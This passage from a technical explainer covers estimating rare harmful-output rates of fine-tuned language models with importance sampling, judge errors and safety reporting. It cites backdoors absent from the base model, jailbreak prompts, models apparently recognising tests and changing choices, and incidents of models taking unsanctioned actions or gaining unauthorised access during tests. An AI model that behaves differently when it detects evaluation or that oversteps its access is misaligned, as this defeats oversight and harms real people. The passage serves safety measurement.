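In theory, this works surprisingly well in Case B. All 10,000 weights are 0.999, so with C = 1 the bound is 0.19%, above the true rate of 0.1%. But the method depends on accounting for nearly all of the tuned model's probability, and almost any variation in the weights makes the bound too loose to be useful. If rounding makes the weights vary by a factor of 1.5, the bound rises above 1%. In the 200-token example, where 10,000 weights often average about 0.23, the bound would be above 77%.

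### Mixing in outputs from the tuned model

A developer who can run the tuned model has a better safeguard, the mixture of whole outputs described in the section on building a reference model. Statisticians call this defensive importance sampling, and *Safe and adaptive importance sampling* (2019) cites a 1995 paper on it by Hesterberg. According to *A weight-bounded importance sampling method for variance reduction* (2018), people usually mix in the original distribution, which here is p.

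With half the complete outputs from each model, the sampling distribution is ½p(y) + ½q(y), and the weight becomes

p(y)/[½p(y) + ½q(y)] = 2w(y)/(1 + w(y)).

This weight stays below 2, so the exploit's weight in Case B falls from 10,000 to 1.9998. Both models have to score each event output, and the developer uses the same formula whichever model produced it. Weighting the base model's samples by w and the tuned model's by 1 would also be right on average, but would not keep the weights below 2.

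The table shows the benefits and drawbacks of the mixture for a total of 10,000 outputs. In the last row, nine in ten failures come from a backdoor that the base model lacks.

| | Relative error, base model only | Relative error, half and half | Relative error, tuned model only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, forms match | 7% | 10% | 316% |
| Case B | 3,160%, nearly always an estimate of 0 | 45% | 32% |
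| Backdoor, total rate 10⁻⁵ | Nearly always a tenth of the true rate | 424% | 316% |

In Case A, giving up half of the base-model samples raises the error only from 7% to 10%. In Case B, the 5,000 tuned-model outputs should contain about five exploits, and the chance that they contain none is under 1%. The mixture fails in the last row because the backdoor is so rare that, even with 5,000 tuned-model outputs, about 96% of runs would still miss it and give a tenth of the true rate.

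The cap also gives a valid M of 2. If none of the 10,000 outputs in the mixture shows the behaviour, the upper bound is 2 × 3/10,000, or 0.0006, the same bound that the 5,000 tuned-model outputs would give on their own. The base model's samples make the estimate for suppressed behaviour more precise, but any certificate against added behaviour comes from the tuned model's outputs.

The tuned model's outputs also allow a direct check. If the base model's samples imply a rate of one in 100,000, and that rate is correct, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least twice in 5,000 tuned-model outputs is about one in 800. Seeing it twice would therefore give the developer good reason to suspect that the base model lacks whatever produced the behaviour in the tuned model.

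The best size for the tuned model's share depends on which error is worse. *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (2026) bounds the variance when a share δ of the samples comes from the safeguard. One part of the bound grows as 1/δ, because a small share protects poorly against a bad proposal, and the other grows as δ/(1 − δ), because safeguard samples replace more useful ones. The 2018 paper on bounded weights offers an alternative that did better than a defensive mixture in its tests. The alternative assumes that the region where the weights are badly behaved contributes little to the answer, and this assumption fails in Case B.

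### Judge errors count for more after reweighting

The analysis so far assumes the labels are correct. Suppose the judge in Case A wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless outputs. Among 10,000 base-model outputs, it flags about ten harmless ones along with the 200 harmful ones. Each harmless output has a weight of about 1.02 and each harmful one a weight of 0.0005, so one wrongly flagged output adds about ten times as much to the estimate as all 200 harmful outputs combined. The resulting estimate is about one in 1,000, which is a hundred times too high.

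The weights also make these mistakes easy to find. Plain sampling gives every flagged output the same weight, but after reweighting, the ten false alarms are the ten heaviest, and a person can read them in a few minutes. A developer should always have people carefully check the heaviest flagged outputs, because a real failure of an unusual form would also rank near the top.

Missed events are harder to correct for. A judge that misses a fifth of harmful answers at random makes the estimate a fifth too low, but if it always misses a particular kind of harmful answer, the estimate leaves out that kind entirely.

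*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) offers certificates that put an upper bound on a judge's error rate. They hold only if the samples used for certification come from the same distribution as the outputs the judge will later evaluate. A certificate based on the tuned model's answers therefore doesn't extend to the base model's answers, which can look very different.

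Ordinary confidence intervals don't account for judge error. When Landesberg and Narayan put 95% intervals around raw judge scores, the intervals contained the true average in none of 50 runs. They recommend recalibrating a judge if it fails their check on trusted labels, or making no claim about absolute levels.

### Prompts, settings and tools

An event rate applies only to the prompts used to estimate it. In tests by Angell and colleagues, harmless rewording changed the rate by several orders of magnitude. Certifying even a modest range of prompts leaves wide margins. *Lumos* (2025) tested ten requests, each with 50 randomly sampled jailbreaks (wordings meant to defeat safety training). The median certified lower bound on safe behaviour was 57% for Llama-3.2-3B and 77% for Qwen3-4B, so for a typical request the certificates allowed unsafe answers up to 43% and 23% of the time, respectively.

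The measured rate also depends on the sampling settings. With the same model and prompt, Nazeri and colleagues found no harmful answers at a temperature of 0.7 and four at a temperature of 1. Safeguards and tools can affect the rate even more. In a UK AI Security Institute test described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs (95% interval 10% to 36%), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. It had internet access and lacked the cyber safeguards that Anthropic includes in its general-release models, so this rate is a poor guide to how often customers would see such actions.

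For an agent, the probability of a whole run includes the probabilities of the tools' responses. These cancel in the weight if the tools behave the same way for both models, so the developer needs only the probabilities of the tokens that the models wrote. The estimate then gives the tuned model's event rate only for the environment where the reference model ran, such as a sandbox with a fake email server.

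Longer use raises the risk of failure, but tests of single turns can't determine by how much. If each turn had an independent 10⁻⁵ chance of failure, a 200-turn task would fail about once in 500 attempts. Turns are seldom independent, though, and an agent that tries to break a rule and fails may try again. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) argues that clean tests can bound the risk of a long campaign only when combined with a model of how much harm failures cause.

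The same paper describes a 2020 result that shows why it can be wrong to multiply the bounds for separate safeguards. Suppose harm requires both that the model write a dangerous answer and that a filter miss it. The model has passed 300,000 tests without a failure, which bounds its failure rate at 10⁻⁵, and the filter has passed 10,000, which bounds its failure rate at 3 × 10⁻⁴. The product of these bounds, 3 × 10⁻⁹, is valid only if the two fail independently. If nothing is known about how their failures are related, the bound is 3/310,000, or just under 10⁻⁵. This larger bound is reasonable, since the dangerous answers that safety training fails to prevent may also be the ones that are hard for the filter to recognise.

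### A model that recognises the test

The tuned model's probabilities depend on the prompt, so a model that treats test prompts differently from real ones has a different event rate on each. Reweighting gives the rate for the prompt the developer scored, and even exact weights don't correct for this difference.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of automated audit transcripts, a judge with access to the model's internal activity concluded that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5 was 32%. cheema objects that the card gives hardly any indication of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether an event rate from the same kind of test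 is too low, or by how much.

A developer can regenerate the last answer in real user conversations, which look less like tests than invented requests do. The developer can also compute the tuned model's probability of giving the same harmful output under a test-like prompt and a realistic one. If the probability is much higher under the realistic prompt, the rate estimated from tests is probably too low.

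### Rare events in developers' safety reports

Developers state many of their most important conclusions about rare behaviour in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) calls it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. One limitation it lists is that misalignment may be harder to find than expected if it appears only in certain contexts. A month later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 put the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "low rather than very low", because of incidents in cybersecurity tests. Words suit a judgement that combines many kinds of evidence, but readers cannot compare "very low" with the number of outputs tested.

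OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) forecasts misaligned behaviour by simulating deployment on the company's internal coding traffic. It uses the regeneration method from the previous section, which estimates a rate for a specific set of tasks.

Converting a count into a rate requires choosing what to divide it by. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. An early search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them and missed a group of transcripts that contained the fourth. Anthropic then ran an automated scan of about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no further cases as severe.

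Four in 481 million is about one in 120 million, while three in 141,000 is one in 47,000, about 2,500 times higher. Anthropic presents neither as a rate, and the larger set deliberately included many transcripts from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A count with two possible denominators this far apart is informative only if the report explains which transcripts gave the model an opportunity to misbehave.

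### What to report

A reader can judge a reweighted event rate if the developer states the following:

- the exact versions of both models, with their numerical precision, system prompts, temperature, truncation, length cap and tools
- where the prompts came from, how many there were and how the average weights them
- the yes/no test, the judge and its cutoff, the judge's error rates on the reference model's outputs, and how many of the heaviest flagged outputs people read
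- the number of outputs and events from each model, including any sample of the tuned model's own outputs
- the estimate with unmodified weights, even if the headline figure uses clipped or smoothed ones
- event ESS, k-hat for the event weights, the largest weight's share of the estimate and the result of the null test
- the method behind any interval, whether it is one-sided, and the maximum weight it assumes
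- whether the developer fixed the sample size in advance, and how many other reference models or settings they tried
- what the fine-tuning could have added, and the weights of any known failures
- any sign that the model recognised the test.

The sample size belongs on the list because a developer who keeps sampling until the result looks good will report rates that are too low. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* uses bounds that remain valid whenever the sampling stops, which require only slightly more samples than a fixed-size bound.

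Suppose the developer in Case A also draws 10,000 outputs from the tuned model and finds no events. The result should then include both an estimated rate and an upper bound. If the tuned model's harmful answers take the same forms as the base model's, the estimated rate is one in 100,000, with a standard error of 7%. Without that assumption, the tuned model's own outputs are the only evidence, and they give a 95% upper bound of three in 10,000.
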